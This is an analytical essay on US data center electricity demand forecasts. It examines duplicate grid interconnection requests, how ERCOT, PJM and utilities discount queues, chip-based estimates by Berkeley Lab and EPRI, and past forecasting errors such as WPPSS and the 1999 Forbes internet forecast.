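Analysts can avoid relying on the queues by counting data centers under construction. In an article opposing a moratorium on data centers, ITIF reported that companies had announced more than 240 GW of new US data centers and that only a third of this was being built, which would be about 80 GW. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie also counts capacity that is fully committed to connect in the next few years. Its head of power, Xizhou Zhou, put the total at more than 116 GW, or about 15 percent of national peak demand. Crooks, in *How can the grid help AI*, reported Zhou's figure from a Climate Week event in New York, apparently held in September 2025.

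These counts are more reliable than the queues because construction is expensive and hard to hide. A developer can file requests for the same data center with four utilities, but it is unlikely to start building at four sites when it needs only one. Counting buildings therefore excludes most duplicate requests without anyone having to identify them. It also excludes sites whose owners are still looking for a tenant or a loan, unless they have already started building.

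In the fall of 2025, ERCOT's queue had over 200 GW of requests in Texas alone, nearly twice what Wood Mackenzie counted as firm in the whole country at about the same time. Some of those requests were for the early 2030s, which a count of current construction wouldn't cover. Even so, it's hard to see how the queue could have been an accurate forecast unless data center construction was about to accelerate enormously.

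Counts of physical construction can also mislead. Developers often build large campuses in phases, so a count may include all of a 1 GW campus when only the first 100 MW building has been started. A builder can finish the walls and roof and then wait years for power. Wood Mackenzie's total depends on whether "fully committed" means that a company has signed a contract that would be expensive to leave, or only that it has announced a firm decision. Construction can also overstate demand on the grid, because some data centers will generate much of their own electricity. ITIF expects the largest technology companies to do this often.

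BloombergNEF, a research firm, estimated that the Texas audit could delay 49.8 GW of data center load, according to *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026). That is about a quarter of the 205 GW that ERCOT found eligible for Batch Zero and a tenth of the whole queue. The estimate measures possible delays, so it doesn't establish how much of the 205 GW developers will build. But it does suggest that BloombergNEF was working from a much shorter list than ERCOT's.

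Announcements and requests have also moved in opposite directions. ITIF reported that new data center deals fell by more than 40 percent between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, and Bailey says developers added half as much to their pipelines. In the next quarter, the Texas queue had its record jump of 178 GW. Both sets of figures could accurately reflect demand, since they cover different areas and slightly different periods. A simpler explanation is that Texas developers were responding to the coming rule change as well as to their customers.

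### Why the low built share proves less than it seems to

Following one group of requests from the day they were filed would be fairer. The published totals don't allow that, but they do give an upper limit on the shares approved and running. The queue held 56 GW in September 2024. If every large load approved by July 2026 was already in that queue, then 9.5 GW, or 17 percent, had been approved after 22 months, and sites drawing 4.4 GW, or 8 percent, were running. The true shares are lower if any of the approved projects joined the queue later.

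Those percentages are low partly because most developers had not planned to finish by then. Henry, an engineer at Texas RE, which monitors the grid's reliability, reported in *Large Load Update* that when the queue stood at just over 200 GW, developers planned to start most projects by the second quarter of 2028 and some as late as the end of 2031. Even if all those developers had been sincere and on schedule, few would have been drawing power in the summer of 2026.

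Some projects were also waiting for approval. The Texas Tribune reported that one company had started the process in the first quarter of 2024 and was still waiting in the fall of 2025, without knowing how much longer it would take. Data on operating data centers alone can't distinguish that company's project from one that its developer never meant to build. A low built share can therefore come from either weak requests, as Borenstein says, or a grid that cannot connect strong ones quickly, which is his other claim.

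Part of this problem will resolve as more of the planned start dates pass. A project that is still unbuilt in 2031 is much stronger evidence of an inflated queue than one that is unbuilt today. Even then, the share built would not show why the other requests failed.

A fall in a queue doesn't show how many of the withdrawn requests were duplicates. Suppose three developers each withdraw a 300 MW request from the same queue. One is building in Oklahoma instead because it got power sooner there, another has lost its tenant, and the third has learned that its substation would cost too much. The queue falls by 900 MW, but only the first developer had filed a duplicate request. ERCOT noted in March that some cancellations had reduced its queue slightly, but it didn't give the reasons. The fall in AEP Ohio's queue is just as hard to interpret.

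If Exelon's estimate is right, about 51 of the 65 GW in its pipeline will not materialize, but the estimate doesn't show why. All 51 GW could be surplus copies, which would mean developers filed about four and a half requests for each real project. It is also possible that there are no duplicates and most developers failed to find land, money or customers. Surplus duplicates would therefore make up at most 78 percent of the pipeline, but the actual share could be much lower.

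Screening doesn't isolate duplicates either. A wealthy developer can pay for engineering studies at two Texas sites while intending to build at only one, and both requests would pass. Screening can also reject a real project over paperwork. When ERCOT reviewed 290 of the computer models that developers had submitted for Batch Zero, it found only about 18 percent acceptable the first time and gave developers 24 days to correct the rest. In July it also received 41 requests for exceptions to the eligibility rules. It did not plan to advance the 21 that concerned the requirement for a qualifying study, though some of those projects may be serious.

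### The missing count of duplicates

Texas now collects some of the information that a direct count would need. ERCOT requires certain large loads in Batch Zero to disclose "substantially similar" requests, as well as their own permits, site work, backup generators and power purchases. According to Mondaq's *ERCOT's Proposed Batch Zero Process*, an earlier proposal would have required them to list similar requests both in ERCOT and elsewhere. That would have covered some of the duplicates in other states.

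ERCOT's August presentation gave no count of the answers. It listed documents that could support other parts of an application, such as equipment purchase orders and contracts with builders, but no additional evidence for the disclosures. For now, ERCOT seems to depend on developers to identify their own duplicate requests.

A better count would match requests by parent company, location and intended tenant, and track what developers did after withdrawing a request. If a company withdrew a request and soon built a similar data center elsewhere, the request was probably a duplicate. Researchers would need confidential records from many utilities to do this, and they would still have to guess at the intentions of companies that built nothing.

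People in Texas attribute the inflated queue at least as much to speculation as to duplicate requests. Cobler reports that ERCOT and data center representatives expect many projects to fail because they lack financing or a committed tenant. When the governor ordered his audit, the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, asked the state to separate "speculative projects" from committed investors, Utility Dive reported. Bailey describes "phantom" data centers mainly as projects without land, a schedule or a customer. Speculative developers can also file in several places, so these accounts don't contradict Borenstein, but they leave open whether duplicates are the main cause.

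The evidence supports Borenstein's claim that the queues overstate what developers will build. ERCOT's managers, a large utility and the data center industry all agree with him, and counts of actual construction are far smaller than the queues. No published data give even a rough estimate of how much of the excess consists of duplicates. ERCOT plans to file the results of its eligibility checks on December 10, 2026, and the filing could include the first count of duplicates for Texas if ERCOT adds up the disclosures.

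## How planners turn requests into demand forecasts

Power plants and transmission lines take years to build, so planners have to forecast demand before anyone has counted the duplicate requests. They start with the requests in the queue, reduce each one to allow for cancellation and delay, and add up what remains. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a utility-funded nonprofit, published a method for doing this in October 2026. EPRI's *DCFlex Deliverables* summarizes the method and describes queue data as a valuable early guide to where and when data centers may appear, but not a reliable indicator of growth by itself.

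Utilities already discount data center requests heavily when they forecast demand. Wilson and Meyer (2025), in *Forecasting for Large Loads*, a report for the grid engineers' association ESIG, put the national pipeline of large loads at several hundred gigawatts. But the utilities' combined forecasts show peak demand rising by only 166 GW by 2030, including growth from all other customers. Borenstein is right that a queue is not a forecast, but most utility planners don't use it as one. Their forecasts could still be too high. In 2022, the same set of forecasts showed peak demand growing by just 24 GW.

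### The usual formula

Most methods multiply each request by three fractions and add up the results:

*L* = Σ *M* × *p* × *r* × *u*

*L* is the expected load in a given year, *M* is the number of megawatts requested, and *p* is the probability that the developer completes the project. The ramp, *r*, is the share of its full size that the data center will have reached by that year, and it is zero if the site won't have opened. *u* is the share of the contracted power that the customer draws at its peak once the data center is fully running.

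Here is an example with invented numbers, for a utility that wants to know its data center load three years from now:

| Request | *M* | *p* | *r* | *u* | Expected load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contract, under construction | 300 MW | 95% | 80% | 70% | 159.6 MW |
| Studies finished, option on land, no tenant | 500 MW | 50% | 50% | 70% | 87.5 MW |
| Application only | 1,000 MW | 10% | 20% | 70% | 14.0 MW |
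| Total | 1,800 MW | | | | 261.1 MW |

The forecast is about 15 percent of the power requested. The largest request makes up more than half of the queue but only 5 percent of the forecast, so uncertainty about it matters less to a planner than uncertainty about the second project.

The 261 MW total is an average, and the actual load will never be exactly that. If the first two projects open and the third doesn't, the load will be 343 MW, and if only the first opens, it will be 168 MW. Georgia Power deals with this by simulating the outcome thousands of times, according to *Forecasting Large Loads in the Age of AI and Data Centers*, a 2025 paper by Bessasparis, Ramirez and colleagues from the consultancy E3. Each run randomly picks an outcome for every project, and the utility uses the median result to adjust its ordinary forecast. The spread of the results shows how far off the median might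 be.

Good values for the fractions are hard to find. Wilson and Meyer report two that ERCOT calculated from experience. Of the large-load projects due to be in service in 2024, 55.4 percent were running by February 2025. Data centers with start dates from 2022 to 2024 drew 49.8 percent of the power they had requested. The figure was higher for the California utility PG&E, whose data centers' peaks averaged about 67 percent of their stated capacity.

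ERCOT's 49.8 percent figure probably combines *r* and *u*, because a data center that opened in late 2024 would still have been installing equipment when ERCOT measured it. A planner who used the figure for *u* and then applied a separate ramp would discount the same delay twice. The 55.4 percent figure has a similar problem, because some of the missing projects were probably delayed rather than canceled.

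Some utilities set the first fraction to zero for any customer without a signed agreement. AEP Ohio does this, according to Bessasparis and colleagues. Arizona Public Service also relies on contract milestones, but it forecasts each of its steadiest large customers individually and compares their ramps with those other utilities have seen. Dominion blends high-growth and low-growth cases into a moderate one. Given the same three requests, AEP Ohio would count only the first, while Dominion's result would depend on how it weighted the cases. Because utilities use such different methods, the sum of their forecasts is hard to interpret.

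### Why discounting doesn't remove duplicates

Suppose a developer files for the same 500 MW data center with five utilities. Each utility reviews the land, the company and the paperwork, and gives the project a 40 percent chance of being built. Leaving aside the ramp and the peak share, each adds 200 MW to its forecast. The five forecasts then total 1,000 MW for a data center that will use at most 500 MW.

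The five utilities' estimated chances add up to 200 percent. If the developer will build at only one site, the true chances can't add up to more than 100 percent, so the average can't exceed 20 percent. No single utility looks careless, since each has cut the request by more than half. A utility could notice the error only if it knew about the other four requests, which it usually doesn't.

A completion rate based on past requests can correct for duplicates without identifying any. If developers have always filed five requests for each data center they built, one in five past requests succeeded. When a developer files five 500 MW requests for one new data center, utilities that apply this 20 percent rate count each request as 100 MW, which adds up to the correct total of 500 MW.

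Applying a historical success rate works only while developers keep filing the same number of requests per project. Suppose the rate is one half because developers used to file two. If they now file five for a 500 MW project, each utility will forecast 250 MW, and the total will be 1,250 MW. Under the model of filing costs described earlier, developers file more copies as power gets scarcer, over a wide range. Historical rates are therefore likely to be too high during a shortage, when utilities most need them.

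If five utilities each count 100 MW for the same 500 MW data center, their combined forecast is correct but each individual forecast is wrong. The utility that gets the data center will have planned for only a fifth of its demand, and the other four will have planned for a customer who never comes. These errors cancel out in a national forecast, but they matter to a utility deciding whether to build a substation.

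Georgia Power's simulation comes closer to addressing the problem, because its weights for each project account for the customer's choice of location and electricity provider. The utility can therefore allow for a serious developer who may build elsewhere, though it still has to guess the odds. In September 2025, David Rosner, then chairman of FERC, asked the country's grid operators how they avoided double-counting large loads in their forecasts.

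### How Texas replaced its 368 GW forecast

Texas has tried two ways of adjusting the loads its utilities submit. In one, ERCOT used historical data in 2025 to reduce them, and expected about 60 GW of additional demand by 2031, according to RTO Insider's *ERCOT* (2025). That fits the adjusted peak of 145 GW that Marty Hopkins cited at the Aspen forum that year.

For the 2026 forecast, state regulators set stricter conditions on what utilities could submit. In February, ERCOT (2026) told the market that utilities had to attach a notarized statement that each large load met those conditions. The preliminary forecast that ERCOT filed in April still had peak demand reaching 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032, more than four times the record at the time. ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, said when it was released that "we believe this forecast to be higher than expected future load growth."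 A notarized statement can confirm that a customer has the required paperwork, but the utility signing it cannot promise that the customer will build.

Texas Scorecard reported that the new rule allowed ERCOT to request a correction if it had "actual historical realization rates" or other objective and independent evidence. ERCOT requested one in May and offered regulators two methods in its *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026).

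The first method was to discount the new forecast using a success rate. ERCOT would take the list of data centers and similar loads that utilities had given it in 2025 and check how many of those due to start by March 1, 2026 had done so. The second method was to drop the submitted list and count the large loads that qualified for the Batch Zero study.

Batch Zero sorts requests into three groups. Base Load projects are mature and fully studied, and they get all the power they were studied for. Studied Load projects wait while ERCOT works out how much the grid can reliably supply. Excluded Load goes to a later study. ERCOT recommended using Batch Zero because the study would lead to a plan for building transmission and the industry had examined its criteria more closely. On June 18 the regulators agreed and told ERCOT to use the Base Load figure, according to its June newsletter.

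Both methods have weaknesses. The success rate would have come from projects planned several years ago, when the queue was much smaller, and might not apply to newer ones. Batch Zero tests how far a project has advanced, not how likely it is to open or how much power it will use. If ERCOT enters each Base Load project at its full size, it will set both *p* and *u* to 100 percent for that group, although its own data suggest that *u* is much lower. Leaving out the other two groups, however, would lower the forecast.

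The change also left Texas without an official long-term forecast for part of 2026. ERCOT skipped its May report on whether the state would have enough power plants. For a national reliability assessment, it submitted a placeholder that combined its base forecast with the large loads from the 2025 adjusted forecast (ERCOT, 2026). ERCOT planned to replace the placeholder in mid-to-late September, but in August it had to ask regulators to excuse it from the deadline for classifying the Batch Zero projects.

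The figures that circulated in the meantime differed widely. Cobler (2026), in *ERCOT*, reported in July that ERCOT expected demand to double by 2032, which would be about 180 GW. In September, Ascend Analytics' *ERCOT Load Continues to Reach Record Highs* (2026) gave ERCOT's forecast as 154 GW by 2035. The lower figure is close to the 2025 adjusted forecast and may have come from it. All of these figures are about half the April figure or less, so the choice of method affects the Texas forecast more than any plausible dispute about AI does.

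Ascend, a consultancy, expects a peak of 120 GW in 2030. According to Wilden (2026), in *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*, it also expects more than 80 percent of the new large loads seeking connection to lack matching generation by then. The 120 GW estimate is therefore closer to a forecast of what the grid can serve than of what customers want.

### How PJM vets its utilities' requests

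PJM starts with a statistical forecast that reflects the weather and the economy. Its utilities then ask for additions, known as large load adjustments, to cover data centers that this forecast would miss. PJM's staff review these requests and can reduce them before adding them to the forecast.

In January 2026 PJM lowered its demand forecast for the next few years, partly because it had vetted data center requests more strictly and partly because it expected less from electric vehicles and the economy. Closer checking can therefore remove some load from a forecast, but PJM did not single out duplicate requests in its explanation.

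PJM still forecasts steep long-term growth, with its summer peak reaching 253 GW in 2046, up from 160 GW in 2025, according to Orrerie's *The Power Bill*, a website that compiles energy figures from other sources. The site also reports that large load adjustments grow by 35.1 GW between 2026 and 2031, while total peak demand grows by 34.6 GW. If those figures are right, PJM expects demand from everything else to fall slightly over those five years, and all the growth it forecasts for that period depends on how well it and its utilities judge data center requests.

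PJM's review also covers only requests in its own region. PJM can compare a request in Virginia with one in Ohio if the utilities give it enough detail, but it would still count a Virginia project whose developer had filed for the same data center in Georgia or Texas.

### Counting chips instead of requests

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory don't use the queues of grid requests. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a June 2026 update for the Department of Energy, starts with the servers and AI chips that manufacturers have shipped or are expected to ship, so duplicate requests don't affect the result.

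The researchers first estimated how many servers would be operating each year, assuming that AI servers last five years on average. They then estimated how much power each type draws. A server's average draw depends on its power when busy, its power when idle and the share of its computing capacity in use. For example, a server that draws 8 kW when busy and 2 kW when idle would average 3.2 kW at 20 percent utilization, the rate the researchers assume for answering users' queries in 2030. Finally, they added the power used by storage, networking and cooling, along with power losses.

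Their central estimate is that US data centers will use 649 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030, up from 192 in 2024. The estimate falls to 521 TWh if all the uncertain assumptions turn out low and rises to 843 if they all turn out high. The most important assumption is how hard the servers work. If idle power and utilization for queries are both higher, the central estimate rises by more than 20 percent with the same chips.

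EPRI instead sorts US data center projects by whether they are under construction, in advanced planning or in early planning, and assumes that a different share of each group will be running by 2030. The low scenario in EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (February 2026) includes most of the projects under construction and 25 percent of those in advanced planning. The medium scenario includes everything under construction, 75 percent of advanced projects and 10 percent of early ones. The high scenario includes all the advanced projects and 30 percent of the early ones. These shares play the same role as *p* in the formula, and they are EPRI's assumptions, not measured completion rates.

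Dividing annual energy by the 8,760 hours in a year gives average power, which puts the estimates for 2030 in the same units:

| Estimate for US data centers in 2030 | Starting point | Energy | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, central case | Chip and server shipments | 649 TWh | 74 GW |
| Smith and colleagues, full range | Chip and server shipments | 521–843 TWh | 59–96 GW |
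| EPRI, low to high | Tracked projects | 380–790 TWh | 43–90 GW |
| International Energy Agency, early 2025 | Equipment shipments | about 430 TWh | 49 GW |

Terawatt-hours are more reliable than percentages of national electricity use for comparing these forecasts. Berkeley's low case is 9.5 percent and EPRI's is about 9 percent, but in terawatt-hours Berkeley's is more than a third higher. The percentages are close because Berkeley divides by a much larger forecast of total US consumption.

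The averages in the table also cannot be compared directly with a queue, because developers request more power than they use on average. Smith and colleagues assume that data centers use about half of their connection capacity, so 74 GW of average power requires 148 GW of connections. They note that the real proportion is poorly documented. At 70 percent, the same average power would require only 106 GW. Even 148 GW for the whole country is less than a third of what developers had requested in Texas alone by July 2026.

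Comparing these estimates with the utilities' own forecasts gives a rough test of whether the forecasts still include duplicate requests after discounting. Wilson and Meyer attribute about 55 percent of the 166 GW in forecast growth to data centers, or 91 GW of new peak demand between 2025 and 2030. In Berkeley's central case, average data center demand grows by about 47 GW over the same years. Both can be right only if the new data centers' average demand is about half their peak. That seems low for customers known for steady use, although Bessasparis and colleagues found that fewer than half of the data centers in one large utility's territory averaged above 80 percent of their peak.

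The utilities' total looks high, perhaps by a third to a half compared with Berkeley's central case, though that is far less than the excess in the queues. Duplicate requests could explain the gap, but so could utilities counting contracted power as if customers would use all of it. The gap also mostly disappears at the top of Berkeley's range, where average demand grows by about 70 GW.

London Economics International made a more skeptical check in 2025. It compared forecasts of US data center growth with the expected world supply of chips and found that the United States would need about 90 percent of that supply through 2030, although it accounted for less than half of global demand. This test is useful because chip supply limits growth regardless of local forecasts. But it depends on how much power each chip uses, which has been changing quickly. Berkeley's researchers found that recent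 industry forecasts had cut the number of AI chips expected in 2030 by as much as half, while expected revenue had gone up. Manufacturers are shipping fewer, more powerful chips, so a limit on the number of chips restricts electricity use less than it appears to.

Berkeley's own method has several weaknesses. It counts all the custom AI chips made for companies such as Google and Amazon as if they were installed in the United States, though some are installed elsewhere. Chip orders extend only six months to two years ahead, so the figures for 2030 rely on analysts' expectations. The model also doesn't limit growth to the power that the grid can supply. And because it gives only a national total, a utility in Ohio can't use it to determine how much to build.

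### Why the careful forecasts have risen too

Several demand forecasts that discount or ignore grid requests have risen sharply, which suggests that duplicate requests don't explain all the growth in the queues. EPRI's 2026 estimates for 2030 are about 60 percent above those it published in 2024. BloombergNEF raised its estimate for 2035 by 83 percent in six months, to 194 GW, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition*.

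(BloombergNEF's 194 GW is probably not average power. Running constantly, that much demand would use 1,700 TWh a year. BloombergNEF puts it at about 20 percent of national consumption, which would make the national total 8,500 TWh, roughly double today's.)

EPRI's explanation is that developers announced and began building many more data centers in the preceding 18 months. It gives the most weight to projects already under construction. EPRI also doubts that better technology will reduce demand much before the end of the decade. Thomas Wilson of EPRI says in *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* (Marshall, 2026) that a much more efficient server would have to "scale up really rapidly" to have much effect through 2028.

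The increase in EPRI's forecast looks less dramatic when compared with Berkeley Lab's forecast. The lab's December 2024 report had already given a high range for 2028, and *Powering Intelligence* describes EPRI's new range as roughly consistent with it. The lab's latest central estimate for 2028, 464 TWh, is still near the middle of its old range. EPRI's 60 percent increase therefore largely brought its forecast into line with one based on different evidence. This agreement is good evidence that demand is real, because project lists and chip shipments are vulnerable to different errors. It is weaker evidence that the outlook has risen much since 2024.

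Berkeley estimates that data centers used 14 percent more electricity in 2024 than in 2023, and that growth rose to 22 percent in 2025, though the figures for the last part of 2025 are projected. Duplicate requests could not have produced this increase, because it comes from equipment in operation.

The jump in BloombergNEF's forecast is harder to assess. Its analysts told reporters that most of the newly added capacity was at an early stage, with few details available, and that many of the companies involved had never built a data center. Speculative requests have the same features. BloombergNEF's Lloyd Arnold did not think these features would necessarily lead to more cancellations, but said they made the projects riskier. Nathalie Limandibhratha, who co-wrote the report with Arnold, showed a gap of about 100 GW between firms' forecasts.

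Skeptics reply that the forecasts share too many assumptions to confirm one another. If AI companies overestimate their future income, they will announce too many data centers, order too many chips and request too much power, and every forecasting method will overestimate demand. Inside Climate News doubts that the companies have found a profitable business model, and adds that voters dislike data centers and that the country will struggle to build enough power plants. The research firm Sightline Climate found in February 2026 that about a third of the data centers due to open that year might open late or not at all.

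The first objection is the most serious for forecasters, since chip counts and construction surveys can't settle it. It applies more to 2035 than to the next two or three years, for which companies have already ordered chips and poured concrete. The objection about power plants concerns supply and doesn't make the demand less real. Local opposition casts some doubt on demand, but less than the first objection does, because a project that one town rejects may move to another.

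### The costs of forecasting too high and too low

A utility that expects too much demand builds equipment it doesn't need, and other customers may have to help pay for it. If it expects too little, it may have to buy power in an emergency, turn away employers or risk shortages. Wilson and Meyer quote Rosner's warning that an error of a few percentage points can affect billions of dollars in investment and bills.

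The best amount of capacity to build depends on the costs of surplus and shortage, so it may differ from the most likely demand. If each unneeded gigawatt costs *a* and each missing gigawatt costs *b*, planners should add capacity until the probability of having enough reaches *b*/(*a* + *b*). That probability is 75 percent if a missing gigawatt costs three times as much as an unneeded one, and 25 percent if the reverse is true.

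This gives planners a sound reason to build for more than the median forecast when blackouts are a danger. It doesn't justify raising the forecast itself, because other planners will add their own margin on top. ERCOT's provisional target for summer is to have 22 percent more generating capacity than forecast peak demand. Under that target, 10 GW of duplicate requests in the forecast would call for 12.2 GW of unnecessary power plants.

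The harm from a shortage also depends on whether the utility can make new customers wait. If it connects every data center on request, too little capacity threatens the whole grid. A low forecast mainly delays the developers if the utility connects them only as power becomes available, as ERCOT intends to do through Batch Zero. The delay can be very expensive for them, but there is less reason to make everyone else pay for capacity built to meet a high forecast.

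A forecast that gets the timing of demand wrong is easier to correct than one that includes demand that doesn't exist. Bessasparis and colleagues compared their base forecast for one utility's territory with a slower one that reached the same total in 2045. The slower forecast had nearly 3 GW less data center capacity in 2035. A utility that had built for the faster forecast would have idle equipment for some years but would eventually use it, whereas equipment built for duplicate requests might never be needed.

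Even if planners forecast the opening date correctly, a customer may later use less power or leave. Wilson and Meyer found that many forecasts omit this risk, although the equipment has to remain useful for decades. Planners can include it in the formula by letting *p* fall again in later years, but data centers of this size are too new for anyone to know how fast it should fall.

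## What earlier forecasts of electricity demand got wrong

Utilities have previously built for demand that never arrived, even without duplicate requests inflating the apparent need. Of the earlier episodes Borenstein cited at Aspen, the nuclear power forecasts of the late 1960s and the internet forecasts of the late 1990s proved wrong, while the spread of air conditioning in the 1950s did increase electricity demand.

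### Seven percent a year

In July 1983 the Washington Public Power Supply System, which public utilities had set up to build power plants, announced that it could not pay $2.25 billion it owed on its bonds. It was the largest public bond failure the country had seen, according to *Why data center growth forecasts are essential*, an article by E3 consultant Stephen Bessasparis in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

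The agency had begun building five nuclear plants because forecasters expected serious shortages in the Pacific Northwest by the 1980s. Demand there had grown by 7 percent a year for two decades, and they assumed this growth would continue. Bessasparis thinks the assumption was reasonable, because anyone who had predicted a slowdown during those two decades would have been wrong.

Small errors in a forecast growth rate take years to become clear. Suppose a region's peak demand is 10 GW in 1970. It reaches 27.6 GW in 1985 if it grows 7 percent a year, but 15.6 GW if it grows 3 percent. The difference of 12 GW is the capacity of about a dozen large reactors. After the first year, however, the gap is only 0.4 GW, which a mild winter could explain. The plants are half built by the time planners can be sure how fast demand is growing.

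The energy shocks of the mid-1970s broke the trend in the Northwest. The agency finished only one of its five plants. Its bonds lost nearly 90 percent of their value right after the default, and the settlements took another decade. Some customers in the region still pay every month for reactors that never produced electricity. Bessasparis blames the forecast for only part of the failure.

Today's planners avoid the Northwest's mistake by adding up individual projects, but this makes their forecasts depend on the plans of a few companies. They still have to commit early because, according to Bessasparis, a large gas plant takes about four years and an average overhead transmission line more than ten, while the most recent nuclear expansion took almost twenty.

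Forecasters kept overestimating demand long after the 1970s. In *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, Koomey, Schmidt and Das (2025) compared past forecasts with actual generation for 14 utilities and grid operators that produce about three-quarters of US electricity. The forecasts were usually too high from 2009 to 2023, before data centers had much effect on them. A utility's forecast can therefore be inflated even if the data center requests it receives are not.

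Forecasts that are too low also do harm. In August 2020 a heat wave pushed California's electricity demand above what planners had prepared for. This and other problems led grid operators to order blackouts that affected nearly half a million people.

### Is today's growth larger?

Whether AI-driven growth exceeds both the air conditioning surge and the nuclear-era forecasts, as Borenstein claimed, depends on the unit.

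US electricity use was roughly 290 TWh in 1950, 690 in 1960 and 1,400 in 1970, according to federal statistics. The table compares these figures with Smith and colleagues' Berkeley Lab estimates for data centers.

| | Electricity added per year | Increase in total US use |
|---|---|---|
| All uses, average for the 1950s | about 40 TWh | about 9% a year |
| All uses, if 7% growth had continued from 1970 | almost 100 TWh in the first year | 7% a year |
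| Data centers, 2025 | about 42 TWh | about 1% |
| Data centers, average forecast for 2024–2030 | about 76 TWh | just under 2% a year |

Data centers added about as many terawatt-hours of electricity demand in 2025 as all uses combined did in an average year of the 1950s. Air conditioning was only part of that earlier growth, so Borenstein is right by a wide margin on this measure.

He is probably also right about air conditioning in percentage terms, though this is harder to check because the national totals don't separate it. To add 1 percent a year to national use, the electricity used for air conditioning would have had to grow by 3 to 7 TWh annually. If a room unit used 1,000 kilowatt-hours each summer, that would mean 3 to 7 million extra units a year, which is a lot for a country of about 50 million households, even allowing for the air conditioning that offices and shops were buying.

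Borenstein's comparison with the nuclear era is weaker. Forecasters who extended 7 percent growth from 1970 expected almost 100 TWh of new demand in the first year and a larger increase every year after that. Data center demand has not grown by that much in a year, and Berkeley's central forecast has it growing by less than that per year on average through 2030. Borenstein may have meant only the growth that nuclear plants were supposed to supply, which would have been smaller.

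If he meant percentage growth in total demand, the claim is wrong for the country as a whole. National electricity use has risen by more than 4 percent since November 2022, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article. That is more than in the previous 15 years combined, which explains why utilities feel something has changed. But it comes to little more than 1 percent a year, far below the rates of the 1950s and 1960s.

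Some regional forecasts are closer to the trend that misled the Northwest. Texas forecasters expect annual electricity use to more than double between 2025 and 2035, which requires growth of at least 7.2 percent a year, slightly more than that trend, but their forecast depends on the disputed data center requests. Koomey and colleagues found that Georgia Power's 2023 forecast had generation rising by about 75 percent in ten years, or 5.8 percent a year. The equivalent forecast for PJM was about 30 percent, or 2.7 percent a year.

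Actual growth is very local. In August 2026 Jonathan Koomey, who has studied the electricity use of computers since the 1990s, showed Ohio manufacturers the demand of four utilities in their state. As Koomey (2026), in *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association*, recounts, only AEP Ohio had grown significantly in recent years. Ireland is the clearest example of what concentration can do. Data centers there more than tripled their electricity use between 2015 and 2022, when they took 18 percent of the national supply, according to the IEA's *Data Centres and Data Transmission Networks*. (The International Energy Agency, or IEA, advises governments on energy.)

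### The internet forecasts of 1999

In "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", published in Forbes on May 31, 1999, columnist Peter Huber and consultant Mark Mills estimated that the internet already used about 8 percent of US electricity and that all computing used 13 percent. They thought it "reasonable to project" that the digital economy would take half the grid's power within a decade. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reproduces the article and the email argument that followed between Mills and Lovins, who ran the research organization now called RMI.

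Huber and Mills built their estimate by adding up the electricity used by different kinds of equipment. They assumed that a typical personal computer and its accessories drew 1,000 watts and that an average user was online for 12 hours a week, and they put the total at about 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year. These figures multiply to only 624 kilowatt-hours, although Huber and Mills thought business use was higher. They then added two or three pieces of network equipment for every device on a desk, along with the servers of the new internet companies.

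Researchers who had measured this equipment objected at once. Bruce Nordman and Alan Meier of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory wrote to Forbes, with colleagues from government and industry, that a computer and monitor used about 150 watts. At that power, 12 hours of use a week comes to 94 kilowatt-hours a year, less than a tenth of the article's figure. They also thought Huber and Mills had counted twice as many business computers as existed.

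Koomey, then also at the Berkeley laboratory, led a fuller check. He and his colleagues went through Mills's assumptions one at a time and replaced them with measured data where they could. This cut the estimate of the internet's electricity use by a factor of about eight. Because Koomey considered it impossible to determine which computers belonged to "the internet", they then counted all office, telephone and network equipment. This equipment, including the electricity used to manufacture it, accounted for about 3 percent of US electricity consumption. *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (Koomey 2000) reports both results.

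National sales figures also supported Koomey's conclusion. Growth in retail electricity sales had slowed from 2.6 percent a year between 1985 and 1995 to 2.1 percent a year since, even though internet use had taken off and the economy was growing faster. Koomey admitted that settling the matter would take several more years of such data. His count of the equipment is better evidence, because sales can slow for many reasons.

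Mills defended his figures before a House subcommittee in February 2000. He compared his method to estimating the size of a stadium crowd from the hot dogs and soft drinks, which he said would at least give a roughly right answer. He had also told Lovins that a federal survey estimated that computers in commercial buildings used 4 percent of the national electricity supply in 1995, close to the 6 percent his model gave for all computers that year. Koomey replied that a rough estimate is only as good as its assumptions, and that Mills was still assuming a computer used 1,000 watts after others had measured its power use.

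Both men had sponsors with an interest in the answer. Mills wrote his original report for the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of a coal industry group, and argued that the digital economy would need more coal. The Environmental Protection Agency, which promoted efficient office equipment, paid for Koomey's work. But Koomey was right about the wattage of computers, which anyone can check with a meter.

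The Forbes forecast also failed. In a presentation, NASEO, the association of state energy offices, compared it with data centers' share of US electricity, which was about 2 percent by 2010. That comparison is a little unfair to Huber and Mills, because their forecast of half the grid also covered computers in homes and offices. A fairer comparison is with Koomey's (2026) estimate, in *New report out today*, that computing of all kinds used about 6 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. Even 15 years after their deadline, that is less than an eighth of the share Huber and Mills expected.

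Borenstein blamed the overshoot on unexpected gains in efficiency. Efficiency did improve, but most of the error in the Forbes forecast came from overestimating how much electricity computers were already using in 1999. Huber and Mills expected computing's share to grow from 13 to 50 percent, a little under fourfold. The same growth from Koomey's 3 percent would have given 12 percent.

### When did usage rise twentyfold?

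To support his point about efficiency, Borenstein said that usage rose twentyfold while electricity consumption less than doubled. Broadband Breakfast gives no source or dates for these figures, but from the wording, they seem to cover the years after the 1990s forecasts.

Data centers' electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, both in the United States and worldwide, according to Koomey and colleagues. Their share of US electricity rose from 0.7 percent to 1.6 percent over the decade to 2010, as slides from the IEA's *Data centres and data transmission networks* (2021) show. This growth was fast, but it started from such a small base that it had little effect on the grid.

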